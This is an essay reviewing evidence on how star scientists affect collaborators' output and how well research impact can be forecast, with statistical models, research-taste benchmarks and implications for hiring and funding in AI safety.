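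Comparing a project's value with and without each person doesn't divide the total among them, however. Suppose a project worth 100 units needs one researcher and one engineer. It is worth nothing if either is missing, so each makes a difference of 100, and the two differences add up to 200. If a second, equally good engineer joins, removing either engineer changes nothing, so each engineer makes a difference of zero, although the project still needs at least one of them.

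Some readers suggested Shapley values, which do add up to the total. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they add across every possible order in which people could join the project. In the second case, the researcher adds 100 in four of the six orders and each engineer adds 100 in one, so the researcher gets about 67 units and each engineer gets about 17. This is a reasonable way to share a prize, but an employer who already has one engineer would still gain nothing on this project from hiring the second.

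So the essay is right that an individual's share of total impact depends on a rule for dividing it, and that without such a rule, a statement such as "the top 1% produce half the impact" has no fixed meaning. The differences relevant to a decision could still be large. Two weeks after publishing the essay, its author tentatively accepted that in some kinds of decision, impact follows a power law when measured by comparing outcomes with and without an action, but still held that supporting work flattens the distribution.

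Employers and funders rarely see the same project both with and without a particular person, so they have to estimate the case they don't see. The sudden deaths of leading scientists are among the few natural experiments that come close to this comparison, because researchers can observe how the scientists' collaborators fare without them.

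## What happens when a leading scientist is lost

People who work with a star scientist may do well for reasons unrelated to the star. Productive scientists tend to choose each other as collaborators, and a well-funded laboratory helps everyone in it. A drop in output after a collaboration ends is also hard to interpret, because people usually part after a project fails, a grant runs out or their interests change, and any of these could cause the drop on its own.

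When a leading scientist dies suddenly, nobody chose the timing, so if their collaborators then produce less, the loss is a much more plausible cause than it would be if the scientist had chosen to leave. Mass expulsions can be informative for the same reason. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, not because their colleagues' research was going badly.

Economists measure such losses with difference-in-differences. Suppose that a star's collaborators average 10 papers a year before the star's death and 10.1 after it. Over the same years, similar people whose star collaborator is still alive go from 10 papers to 11. Without the death, the first group would probably have reached 11 papers too, so they lost 0.9 papers a year, or about 8%. Comparing only their own output before and after the death would miss this loss. The method assumes that both groups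 would otherwise have followed the same path. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups had similar trends in output before the death.

### How much collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) applied this method to American medical research. It started with 10,349 star scientists, roughly the top 5% of life scientists by funding, citations, patents or honours. Of these, 248 died at 67 or younger while still active in research, and 112 of those deaths were sudden and unexpected. On average, the 248 died at 57 and had published about 140 papers.

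The 112 stars had written papers with 5,267 other medical school faculty members. Azoulay and colleagues matched 96% of these collaborators with people of similar career age and past output who had worked with a living star. They counted everyone's papers each year, giving more weight to papers in journals whose articles are cited more often. This is a crude adjustment for quality because it treats all papers in the same journal equally.

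After a star's death, the collaborators' output fell by 8.2% relative to the matched group. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by 5.3%. The decline grew over time, became clear only after three or four years, and showed no sign of recovery, so grief is an unlikely explanation. When Azoulay and colleagues assigned random, fictitious death dates to the stars in the matched group, they found no effect, as expected.

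The estimate depends on the sample. In a 2007 draft, Azoulay and colleagues studied 137 stars and reported a fall of 8% to 18%. A year later, they studied 161 stars and reported 5% to 10%. The final estimate of 5% to 8% is the most credible because it comes from the smaller group who died unexpectedly. All three versions report a real and lasting loss, but the changes in the estimate are a reason not to treat 8% as precise.

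### Ideas, skills and help

Azoulay and colleagues found that collaborators did not lose more when the star had close ties to the panels that award government research grants. Former trainees and people at the star's own institution didn't lose noticeably more than others either. These findings suggest that stars don't help their collaborators mainly through access to grants and jobs.

Collaborators who worked on questions similar to the star's lost more output. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each collaborator's papers with those on the star's papers, leaving out joint work. By their estimates, output fell by about 17% for the quarter of collaborators with the most overlap and by 6.5% for the rest. (They give 12.2% for the closest quarter, but that is roughly how much more this quarter lost than the rest.) The difference between the two groups is only just statistically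 significant. Collaborators of the most-cited stars also seemed to lose more, 11% compared with 3%, though this difference is less certain.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, studied closeness in more detail, using 63 unexpected deaths of star scientists and 9,263 star–co-author pairs. They treated two journals as close if they cite similar journals, and two scientists as close if they publish in close journals. They compared close and distant co-authors with those at a middle distance, whose number of papers hardly changed after the star's death.

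Close co-authors wrote 11% fewer papers than the middle group, and their output weighted by journal was 18% lower. Distant co-authors wrote 13.5% fewer papers but showed no clear loss of quality. Si and Wang argue that close co-authors lose a source of ideas, while distant ones lose skills they can't easily replace. A biologist who loses a statistician, for example, may finish fewer studies without having worse ideas.

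The result for distant co-authors is the weaker of the two. Si and Wang chose the group boundaries after looking at the data, although they report that other boundaries gave similar results. A formal test also couldn't rule out that losses only rise or only fall with distance, rather than being smallest at middle distances.

A scientist can be productive without being much help to others. In 2012 Alexander Oettl measured helpfulness, which citation counts alone would not have shown, by counting how often other scientists thanked a person in the acknowledgements of their papers. After a helpful scientist died, co-authors produced lower-quality work, though not fewer papers. The death of a productive but unhelpful scientist had no measurable effect on co-authors.

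### A star's total effect on other people's output

Economists call one researcher's effect on the output of others a spillover. A loss of a few percent per collaborator can add up to a large spillover, because stars have many collaborators. Azoulay and colleagues counted an average of 47 per star. If each lost 5.3% of their output, the total is

47 × 0.053 ≈ 2.5

times the yearly output of an average collaborator. While alive, the star therefore added about as much to other people's output as 2.5 additional researchers would have produced. The statistical uncertainty is wide, from about 0.3 to 4.5 researchers. Including joint papers raises the central estimate to 3.9, but this counts the star's own lost papers, and counts each of them once for every collaborator on it.

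The stars had also published about 1.6 times as many papers as the average collaborator, partly because they were about eight years older. Together, this higher output and the spillover suggest that the death of one star reduced output by about as much as the loss of four average collaborators would have, before anyone else filled the gap.

However, the collaborators' mean weighted output in the year of the star's death was 19, more than twice their median of 8. The same spillover therefore equals the output of about six median collaborators.

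The estimate could be too high, because it counts a lost paper twice if two collaborators wrote it together, or too low, because Azoulay and colleagues left out students, postdocs and most people outside American medical schools. Si and Wang's data include many more kinds of co-authors, about 147 per star. If all of them lost 5.3% of their output, the total loss would equal the output of nearly eight researchers. But nobody has shown that the loss extends evenly to so many people, and Si and Wang chose unusually prolific stars.

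These figures show that ranking scientists by their own papers or citations misses part of what some of them contribute, because the benefit appears in their colleagues' records. The figures don't measure the value of a star scientist's best idea, which could be far greater than its share of the paper count.

### Outsiders who enter after a star dies

A leading scientist's death can be a loss to collaborators without being a loss to the field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to the research topics of 452 star scientists after they died. They defined 3,076 narrow subfields, each made up of the papers most similar in topic to one of a star's recent papers, and compared them with about 31,000 subfields of living stars. They did not count the stars' own papers.

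After a star scientist died, their collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the increase was larger than the decrease in number of papers. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, collaborators would go from 11 papers to about 9, and others from 89 to about 97. The total would rise to about 105, but a rise of that size could be due to chance.

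Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and were less likely to build on work from inside the subfield. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
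|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

These results are compatible with the losses in *Superstar Extinction*, which follows a star's collaborators rather than the star's subfields. A death can deprive collaborators of a source of ideas and still give newcomers an opening. The collaborators' output fell much more within the star's subfields than overall, which suggests that many moved to other topics. Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The deaths therefore changed who worked on what, and whether science gained depends on the value of the work the newcomers gave up.

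### How incumbents keep outsiders away

Few of the stars had formal power to keep people out. Shortly before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the main government grant panels, and another three edited journals. Outsiders probably stayed away because they expected little success against a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only 4% after the death of a less-cited one.

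A star's collaborators may also keep outsiders out of a subfield after the star dies. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, outsiders' work grew by 14% if few or no collaborators had recently served on grant panels, but did not grow if more of them had. Outsiders also entered less often when a subfield's papers were very similar or its authors mostly wrote with one another. These comparisons are only suggestive, because although the deaths were close to random, the differences between subfields were not, and many of the gaps could be due to chance.

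Blocking outsiders can have benefits. Azoulay and colleagues point out that shared assumptions and methods may help a new field build on its own results, and that the prospect of leading a field may encourage people to take risks. They draw no conclusion about whether society would be better off if stars had less influence.

### Students, colleagues and rivals

The dismissals in Nazi Germany let researchers compare a star scientist's effect on students with the effect on colleagues. German universities lost about 18% of their mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Some departments lost more than half of their staff, while others lost nobody.

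*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) compared doctoral students in these departments, measuring a department's quality by its professors' average citations. An increase of one standard deviation in quality made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

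Colleagues were much less affected. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2012) studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany and found that losing even very strong colleagues from their department did not reduce their output. An earlier version of the paper reports that professors did depend strongly on the quality of their co-authors. Its explanation is that established professors have contacts elsewhere, whereas students rely on the people around them.

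Departments as a whole still suffered, because they lost the dismissed scientists' work and then hired weaker replacements. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* finds that when a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted for decades. When a department lost 10% of its buildings to wartime bombing, its output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered. Dismissing stars did the most damage. In a London School of Economics post, Waldinger warns that modern research relies far more on expensive equipment, so people may no longer matter so much more than facilities.

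An influx of talented people can also harm those already in a field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated, some to the United States. In 2012 George Borjas and Kirk Doran reported that American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with that of the Soviets became less productive. The newcomers brought new ideas but also competed for limited jobs and journal space. Borjas and Doran later found clear losses among mathematicians who stayed behind when their strong co-authors left. Their results, like Waldinger's, suggest that a leading scientist mainly benefits students and co-authors, not everyone nearby.

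### Inventors and company research

Losing an ordinary collaborator can also hurt. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell's *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2015) used American tax and patent records to study the early deaths of 4,714 inventors, most of whom were not stars. Eight years later, their co-inventors were earning 4% less and producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have. Jaravel and colleagues attribute this to losing what a team has built up by working together.

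That is a larger percentage fall than the one after a star scientist's death. Patents and papers are different measures, and inventors may depend more on each partner, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they show that a fall in collaborators' output does not by itself prove that the person who died was exceptional. To show that stars matter more than others, a study has to compare the effects of their deaths with the effects of less eminent people's deaths in the same field. The comparison between more-cited and less-cited stars is a step towards this, but it covers only people already in the top 5%.

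Companies may be able to limit the damage. *Filling the Gap* (2026) covers 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany and about 3,500 people who had patented with them. Bocconi University says each inventor who died was matched with a living one of similar age, field, patent record and employer size. The surviving co-inventors became moderately less productive overall, but those who worked for the same employer as the person who died did not. An employer that wants a project to continue has a reason to give the remaining team more resources or better conditions, which can partly offset the loss.

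### What carries over to AI safety

None of these studies covers AI safety, and the medical stars worked in a much larger and older field. The effect on students is probably the most relevant finding. With about 2,000 fellows expected in training programmes in 2026, experienced supervisors are scarce. If a mentor with eight fellows leaves, the field loses little as long as other mentors can take them on. If those mentors are already full, eight people are left without a supervisor at the stage when supervision seems to matter most. Judging researchers only by their own papers may therefore greatly undervalue those who train many newcomers well.

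Established researchers at different organizations probably depend less on one another, unless they work together on the same narrow problem. Some approaches to AI safety have only a few specialists. Losing one could slow the others for years, as the loss of a star scientist did for medical researchers working on similar ideas.

Outsiders could fill part of the gap more easily in AI safety than in medicine. Machine learning is a large neighbouring field, and newcomers can catch up with some safety topics within months. Outsiders are already entering while the field's leaders are active. Authors with no visible tie to a specialist safety organization or funder now write most of the safety papers at the main conferences, which is weak evidence that the leaders do not keep many people out. But outsiders who need grants depend on a few specialist funders, and given the results on grant panels,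 those funders have a reason to include reviewers who have never worked with the leading researchers on a topic.

More papers from outsiders might not mean more progress on safety. In medicine, the outsiders' work was highly cited, but citations are a poor guide to whether research reduces AI risk. Outsiders from machine learning might bring better methods, or they might shift a topic towards questions that are easier to publish on but matter less for preventing a catastrophe.

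AI companies can replace people more quickly than universities can because they have money, many applicants and large staffs. A company also keeps its computing power and code when a researcher leaves. The evidence on German inventors suggests that colleagues inside the company would recover faster than collaborators outside it. Azoulay and colleagues expect that insiders are more likely to take over from a star where research needs expensive equipment, because the institutions that control the equipment decide who can use it. Outsiders may find it especially hard to continue work that requires access to a company's most advanced models.

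### Why departures from AI companies are not natural experiments

Well-known researchers often leave AI companies, but what happens next is a poor measure of their importance, because they choose when to leave, often for reasons that also affect their colleagues. In May 2024, for example, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had co-led a safety team. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and OpenAI disbanded the team. If its remaining members then produced less safety research, the cause could have been the loss of their leaders, the company's priorities or the end of the team.

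People who leave also continue to work. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, so his former colleagues could still read his papers, ask his advice or follow him there. When several people move together, the field loses less than their old employer does, because much of their work continues elsewhere. They may also achieve more in their new jobs.

Finding a comparison group is difficult too. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they compete for the same people, so a departure from one often affects another. A company can also decide to publish less at the same time as a leading scientist leaves, so a fall in published papers would be weak evidence that the departure slowed its research.

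A better test would use departures that depend on chance. For many years the United States allocated many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery. Comparing teams whose members won with similar teams whose members lost would be much closer to the studies of sudden deaths, although few AI safety teams would have had enough applicants to give a clear answer.

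## How much of the difference in impact can be predicted

The deaths of star scientists show how much they contributed, but only afterwards. Employers and funders have to decide beforehand, so they need to know how much the best available forecasts of impact differ between people and projects. These forecasts can differ less than the eventual results do, and a simple model shows by how much.

### Splitting the variance

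Suppose the logarithm of a project's impact is the sum of two parts:

log impact = F + U

F is the part a forecaster can foresee before the project starts, for example from the proposal and the team's record. U is everything else, such as whether the experiment works, whether another group publishes first and whether a company adopts the result. If F and U are independent and normally distributed, their variances add:

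σ² = σ_F² + σ_U²

If a field has σ = 2, its variance is 4, and if a quarter of that is forecastable, σ_F² is 1 and σ_U² is 3. The 99th percentile of actual impact is then exp(2.33 × 2), or about 105 times the median, and the top 1% of projects account for about 37% of the total. The forecasts have a σ of only 1, so their 99th percentile is about 10 times the median, because halving σ takes the square root of the ratio. The 1% of projects with the best forecasts account for about 9% of the expected total. Luck raises every project's expected impact by the same factor, exp(σ_U²/2) or about 4.5, so it leaves the ratios between forecasts unchanged.

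The table keeps σ at 2 and varies the forecastable share of the variance.

| Forecastable share | 99th percentile of forecasts / median | Expected share of the top 1% by forecast | Chance of picking the better of two random projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5% | 60% |
| 25% | 10 | 9% | 67% |
| 50% | 27 | 18% | 75% |
| 75% | 56 | 28% | 83% |
| 100% | 105 | 37% | 100% |

The last column comes from the formula 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the forecast and the logarithm of impact. ρ equals the square root of the forecastable share.

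A project with a much higher forecast than another can still do worse. If forecasts explain a quarter of the variance, a project at the 99th percentile of forecasts does worse than one with a median forecast about one time in six. At that level of accuracy, only about one in eight of the projects in the top 1% by forecast end up in the top 1% by results.

Nobody has measured how much of the difference in impact can be predicted in AI safety, so the quarter is only an example. Under the Q model, even someone who knew every scientist's Q exactly could predict only 18% of the difference in citations between single physics papers. Daniel and Todd calculate that if every scientist wrote the same number of papers, the top 1% by Q would expect 3.1% of the citations, while the top 1% of single papers get about 10%. How early anyone can estimate Q depends on the signals in a young researcher's record.

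### Heavy-tailed results without heavy-tailed forecasts

Daniel and Todd make the point in a more general form. Suppose performance Y is the product of a factor X, which an employer can measure, and an independent factor X′, which nobody can. The best forecast is then

E[Y | X] = X × E[X′]

E[X′] is the same number for everyone, so the distribution of forecasts has the same shape as the distribution of X, however heavy the tail of X′ is. Their example is a lottery. Winnings are extremely unequal, and people who buy more tickets can expect to win more. But if everyone buys between one and three tickets, no one's forecast winnings are more than three times anyone else's.

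The same holds if performance is the product of normally distributed ability and log-normal luck. If ability averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, a person at the 99th percentile of ability has expected results 1.35 times those of a person with median ability. The top 1% by ability would account for about 1.4% of the expected total, even if luck caused the top 1% by results to account for more than a third. So a test that correlates with success in a heavy-tailed field may still reveal only small differences between candidates.

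Daniel and Todd nevertheless guess that forecasts are often heavy-tailed for complex work such as research. If performance is the product of 100 independent factors and an employer can measure 50 of them, the product of those 50 will also be heavy-tailed. If the factors are of equal size, this example corresponds to the 50% row of the table. They also cite a Canadian programme that rated inventions before launch. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those with the lowest. The raters could therefore predict success to some extent, but success rates are weak evidence of how large the successes were. Daniel and Todd say that their guess rests more on general impressions than on the studies they reviewed, and that the review made them slightly less confident in it.

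Daniel and Todd only partly accept that someone who doesn't know how heavy the tail of the forecasts is should act as if it were very heavy. The argument for doing so is that the outliers dominate the average of the possibilities. Suppose a funder gives a 10% chance to σ_F = 2, where the top 1% by forecast would account for 37% of the total, and a 90% chance to σ_F = 0.5, where they would account for 3.4%. The expected share is 0.1 × 37% + 0.9 × 3.4%, or about 7%, which is twice the thin-tailed figure but far below the heavy-tailed one. The heavy-tailed possibility would dominate the average only for much rarer people, such as the top one in 10,000, and few employers ever see such a candidate.

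A reader of their review objected that predictability depends on the forecaster at least as much as on the world. Someone who could simulate the world perfectly from the day before an election would get the same winner every time, however uncertain the result looked to everyone else. In the model, σ_F therefore depends on who is forecasting and when. A recruiter with a CV might foresee a tenth of the variance, and a colleague who has worked with the candidate for a year might foresee half. Given what each knows, the recruiter can be right to treat a candidate at the 99th percentile as four times as good as the median one, and the colleague can be right to say 27 times.

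### Expected and actual cost-effectiveness

In a similar debate about charities, some advocates of effective giving say that cost-effectiveness differs by factors of thousands. Tomasik replied in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014) that this may be true of charities' actual results, but not of their expected results. If charities bought lottery tickets, the winners would be a million times as effective as the losers, but donors couldn't pick the winners in advance. He defines expected value as the estimate someone would reach after studying a charity for years. He suspects that many charities differ by a factor of 10 to 100 on this measure, and that those within one field usually differ by less than about 5.

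One of his reasons is that every project has side effects, such as training staff or developing methods, and no project is equally outstanding in all of them. In his example, charity A scores 1,000 on its main effect and charity B scores 1. With three side effects added, the totals are 1,030 and 7, and the ratio falls from 1,000 to 147. Another reason is that other donors also look for good projects, so they would probably have funded an outstanding one anyway.

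He applied this to AI safety. In 2014 he guessed that about $1 million a year went to the problem of controlling advanced AI, so extra money seemed to have an enormous return. But if the topic was going to become mainstream, later work would dwarf the early work and much of it would have happened regardless. By late 2017 he thought this forecast had largely come true. He added that early work could still be very valuable if it made the topic mainstream.

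*Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014) disputes the first argument's assumption that side effects add to the direct effect. If they multiply it instead, and the two are independent, a thousandfold difference in expected direct effect remains a thousandfold difference overall. Research has both kinds of side effect. A fellowship that trains ten people does some good even if their project fails, so the benefit of training is added to the project's direct effect. Better results also attract more people to build on them, which is closer to multiplying the direct effect.

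Tomasik judged his range rather than measuring it. If a factor of 5 separates the 99th percentile from the median, σ_F is about 0.7 and the top 1% by forecast would account for only 5% of the expected total. He also limits the claim to extra money. He thinks some academics matter hundreds of times as much to their field as others, but such people rarely lack funding. His argument therefore gives a grantmaker reason to expect modest differences between the proposals that still need money, but it is hardly relevant to how much an employer gains from hiring one researcher over another.

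### How far safety researchers agree about proposals

The most direct evidence from AI safety concerns research taste. For *TASTE*, a benchmark that Anthropic published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had written all 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for yet. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

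Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, the two researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but these made up only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Neither discussion nor strong confidence alone was enough to reach that level, as agreement was 59% for confident judgements before discussion and 49% for all judgements after it.

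For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate how well an experienced researcher would do, they drew a score for each proposal at random from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal as the first researcher's 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, that researcher agreed with the first 83% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the first researcher 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance.

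The 77% comes from unusually clear cases, so it doesn't show how often two reviewers would agree about an ordinary pair. The comparison with AI models is also uneven because, as a reader pointed out in the *TASTE* discussion on LessWrong, the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked first. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

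In recordings of the discussions, 37% of disagreements had causes that more care might fix: someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question, or a researcher didn't know of earlier work. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

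Nobody has carried out the proposals, so TASTE cannot show whether the preferred ones would have achieved more. Agreement between researchers still limits how accurate they can be on average. When two researchers disagree about which of two proposals is better, only one of them can be right, so two who agree on 53% of pairs can average at most 53% plus half of the remaining 47%, or 76.5% correct. High agreement would not guarantee accuracy, because two researchers could agree on every pair and always be wrong.

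Under the model, if real differences in impact were all that two researchers' scores had in common, 53% agreement would mean that one score predicts about 9% of the variance. With so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter. Shared biases would lower it, because they make researchers agree without making their scores more accurate. But a single language model wrote all the proposals, and an automatic filter had already removed the weaker ones. Proposals from real applicants probably differ more, which would make the better ones easier to identify.

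### Judging forecasts by results

Other tests of research taste check judgments against outcomes instead of opinions, though so far mostly in AI research outside safety. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of two competing methods from published papers had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers judged 45 pairs in their own specialities, one of which was alignment, with five people on each pair. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Individual researchers sided with the majority in 75% of their answers, compared with the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

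Wen and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs. It was right on 64% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a full set of 1,585. Forty-five pairs are too few to measure the model's lead over the experts precisely, and winning on a benchmark is not the same as having an impact. Still, the larger set shows that outcomes were partly predictable from the descriptions, even though the experts apparently couldn't predict them, which supports the view that predictability depends on the forecaster.

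In an Anthropic study, AI agents ran their own experiments to find methods for reducing ten known alignment failures, and 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods of their own. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results. The researchers' sense of where to begin was therefore of little use for these problems, though it may matter more where nobody has defined the failure or found a way to score it.

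In 2025, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduced TastyBench, which measures taste by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations in its first 15 months. The benchmark ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by this rate, and AI models try to predict the ranking by comparing the papers' ideas two at a time without seeing the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted the ranking poorly. A commenter asked whether human researchers would do any better, but TastyBench has no human scores for comparison. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the test leaves out the easier task of telling papers that gain an audience from papers that nobody reads.

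Citation velocity is an observed outcome, so unlike TASTE it doesn't depend on a panel's agreement. But it measures attention rather than reduced risk, and a forecaster could predict it well by knowing what is fashionable. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) has the same weakness, because it defines taste as skill at judging and proposing ideas that will gain many citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead tests whether AI models can predict which problems and methods researchers later choose, but warns that closely matching those choices does not imply better research. No published test yet compares forecasts of safety projects with how much the projects reduced risk.

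### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate and takes that estimate at face value will tend to be too optimistic, even if each option's estimate is correct on average. This is because the estimates contain random error, and the highest estimate is likely to be one that error has pushed up.

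*Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 standard deviations for 30 options, and the figure for 100 is about 2.5. If the errors are instead in the natural logarithm of each estimate, again with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 equally good applicants will typically seem about 12 times as good as they are.

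The curse is weaker when one option really is far ahead. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. According to their corrected 2007 figures, when neighbouring options are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (originally reported as 0.22) and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time. An employer should therefore be most sceptical when several candidates look almost equally strong.

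The remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average, and further when it is less reliable. If real differences and errors both have a σ of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the correct adjustment halves the distance from the average on that scale, so a candidate who seems 100 times as good as the median is probably about 10 times as good. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking when all the estimates are equally reliable, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that the ranking can change when some are noisier than others. Suppose one applicant seems 20 times as good as the median on slight evidence (an error σ of 1), and another seems 10 times as good on stronger evidence (an error σ of 0.5). After adjustment, the best guesses are 4.5 and 6.3 times the median, so the second applicant is ahead.

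To adjust correctly, an employer has to know how much candidates really differ, but past estimates of this are misleading. Errors in those estimates, like luck in citation counts, make a field look more heavy-tailed than it is. *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* acknowledges this problem in its own data on health programmes.

The history of the optimizer's curse is a small example of unpredictable success. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes an article he co-wrote that came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and overlapped heavily with it. Other researchers have cited his article three times in about 20 years. He thinks Smith and Winkler's paper was better, but he also blames his own dull title.

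### When the errors have the heavier tail

The optimizer's curse leaves people disappointed, but picking the highest estimate usually still beats picking at random. Under stricter conditions even that advantage can disappear. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied AI systems trained to earn high ratings, but one of their theorems applies to any selection by score. Let the score be the sum of true value V and error X, and suppose someone accepts only options that score above a bar. As the bar rises without limit, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options if

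- V and X are independent;
- V has a finite average;
- X is subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two such errors is huge, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it;
- the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor proportional to the size of the value.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 proposals have true values spread evenly from 0 to 10. Reviewers score 990 of them perfectly but overrate a random ten by 100 points. A funder who accepts every proposal that scores above 9 gets about 99 excellent ones and the ten overrated ones, and their average true value is 9.1. If the funder accepts only proposals that score above 10, it gets just the overrated ones, and their average true value is 5, the same as for proposals chosen at random.

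The opposite happens when the errors have very thin tails. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true value of the accepted options rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet the last condition. A heavy tail in impact also protects the funder if it is heavier than the tail of the errors. The first theorem then applies with V and X exchanged, so an extreme score mostly reflects extreme value.

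Which case applies to safety research depends on the kind of errors reviewers make. If they misjudge projects by some percentage, and both impact and the errors are log-normal, then the logarithms are normal and raising the bar for selection keeps raising the expected logarithm of impact. The danger is rare, extreme misjudgements, such as considering a proposal revolutionary because nobody on the panel noticed a fatal flaw. Nobody has measured the tail of such errors in AI safety hiring or grantmaking.

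Both theorems describe what happens as the bar rises without limit, but a funder who accepts one proposal in ten may be far from the point where selection stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also say that the assumption of independence seems to fail in practice. In research, the most unusual projects are probably both the hardest to judge and the most variable in value. Some of them could do harm, so choosing the projects with the highest scores could be worse than choosing at random. A second assessment by people who have not seen the first score is a better check on an extraordinary proposal than a higher bar, because they may notice a flaw that the first panel missed.

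## Early-career signals and hot streaks

An employer or funder usually has the person's record as well as a proposal. For someone new to research, that record may be one paper, a degree and some school prizes. Studies of scientists, athletes and chess players seem to disagree about how well such early results predict exceptional work later, and none of these studies covers AI safety.

### How well early papers forecast later ones

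For scientists with at least 100 papers, Sinatra and colleagues used the first 20 papers to estimate Q, each scientist's constant factor in their model of citations, and then forecast the scientist's h-index after 40 papers. The forecast missed by more than two standard deviations for 29% of the scientists. When they used the first 50 papers to forecast the h-index after 70, it missed by that much for 19%. If the model's margins of error were right, only about 5% of forecasts would miss by that much. The 20-paper test is also easier than it sounds, because half of the papers that determine the h-index at paper 40 were already used to estimate Q.

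When Sinatra and colleagues ranked the physicists by several measures, Q was the best at picking out Nobel laureates and the number of papers was the worst. Total citations, the h-index and citations to a physicist's most-cited paper fell in between and did about equally well. Q was still the best predictor when they estimated it from early papers only.

The model's own estimates show how much a short record can reveal. Averaging over n papers cuts the variance due to luck from 0.93 to 0.93/n, while the variance due to Q stays at 0.21. The record therefore reveals this share of the variance in Q:

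share = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

| Papers with full citation counts | Share of the variance in Q revealed | 99th percentile of forecast Q / median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.4 |
| 20 | 82% | 2.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 2.9 |

A scientist's first few papers are the most informative. Three papers are enough to identify people whose future papers should get about twice as many citations as the median scientist's. Even an unlimited record would not raise that figure above 2.9 times.

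Full citation counts take a long time to collect, because Sinatra and colleagues count a paper's citations ten years after publication. A scientist who writes two papers a year finishes the twentieth in year ten, and its count is complete only in year twenty. Daniel and Todd think the citation record allows an estimate of Q from about 15 years into a career. By then, most of the decisions that a forecast could have improved have already been made. An employer can instead use citations two years after publication, but these are noisier and favour fashionable topics.

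### Hot streaks

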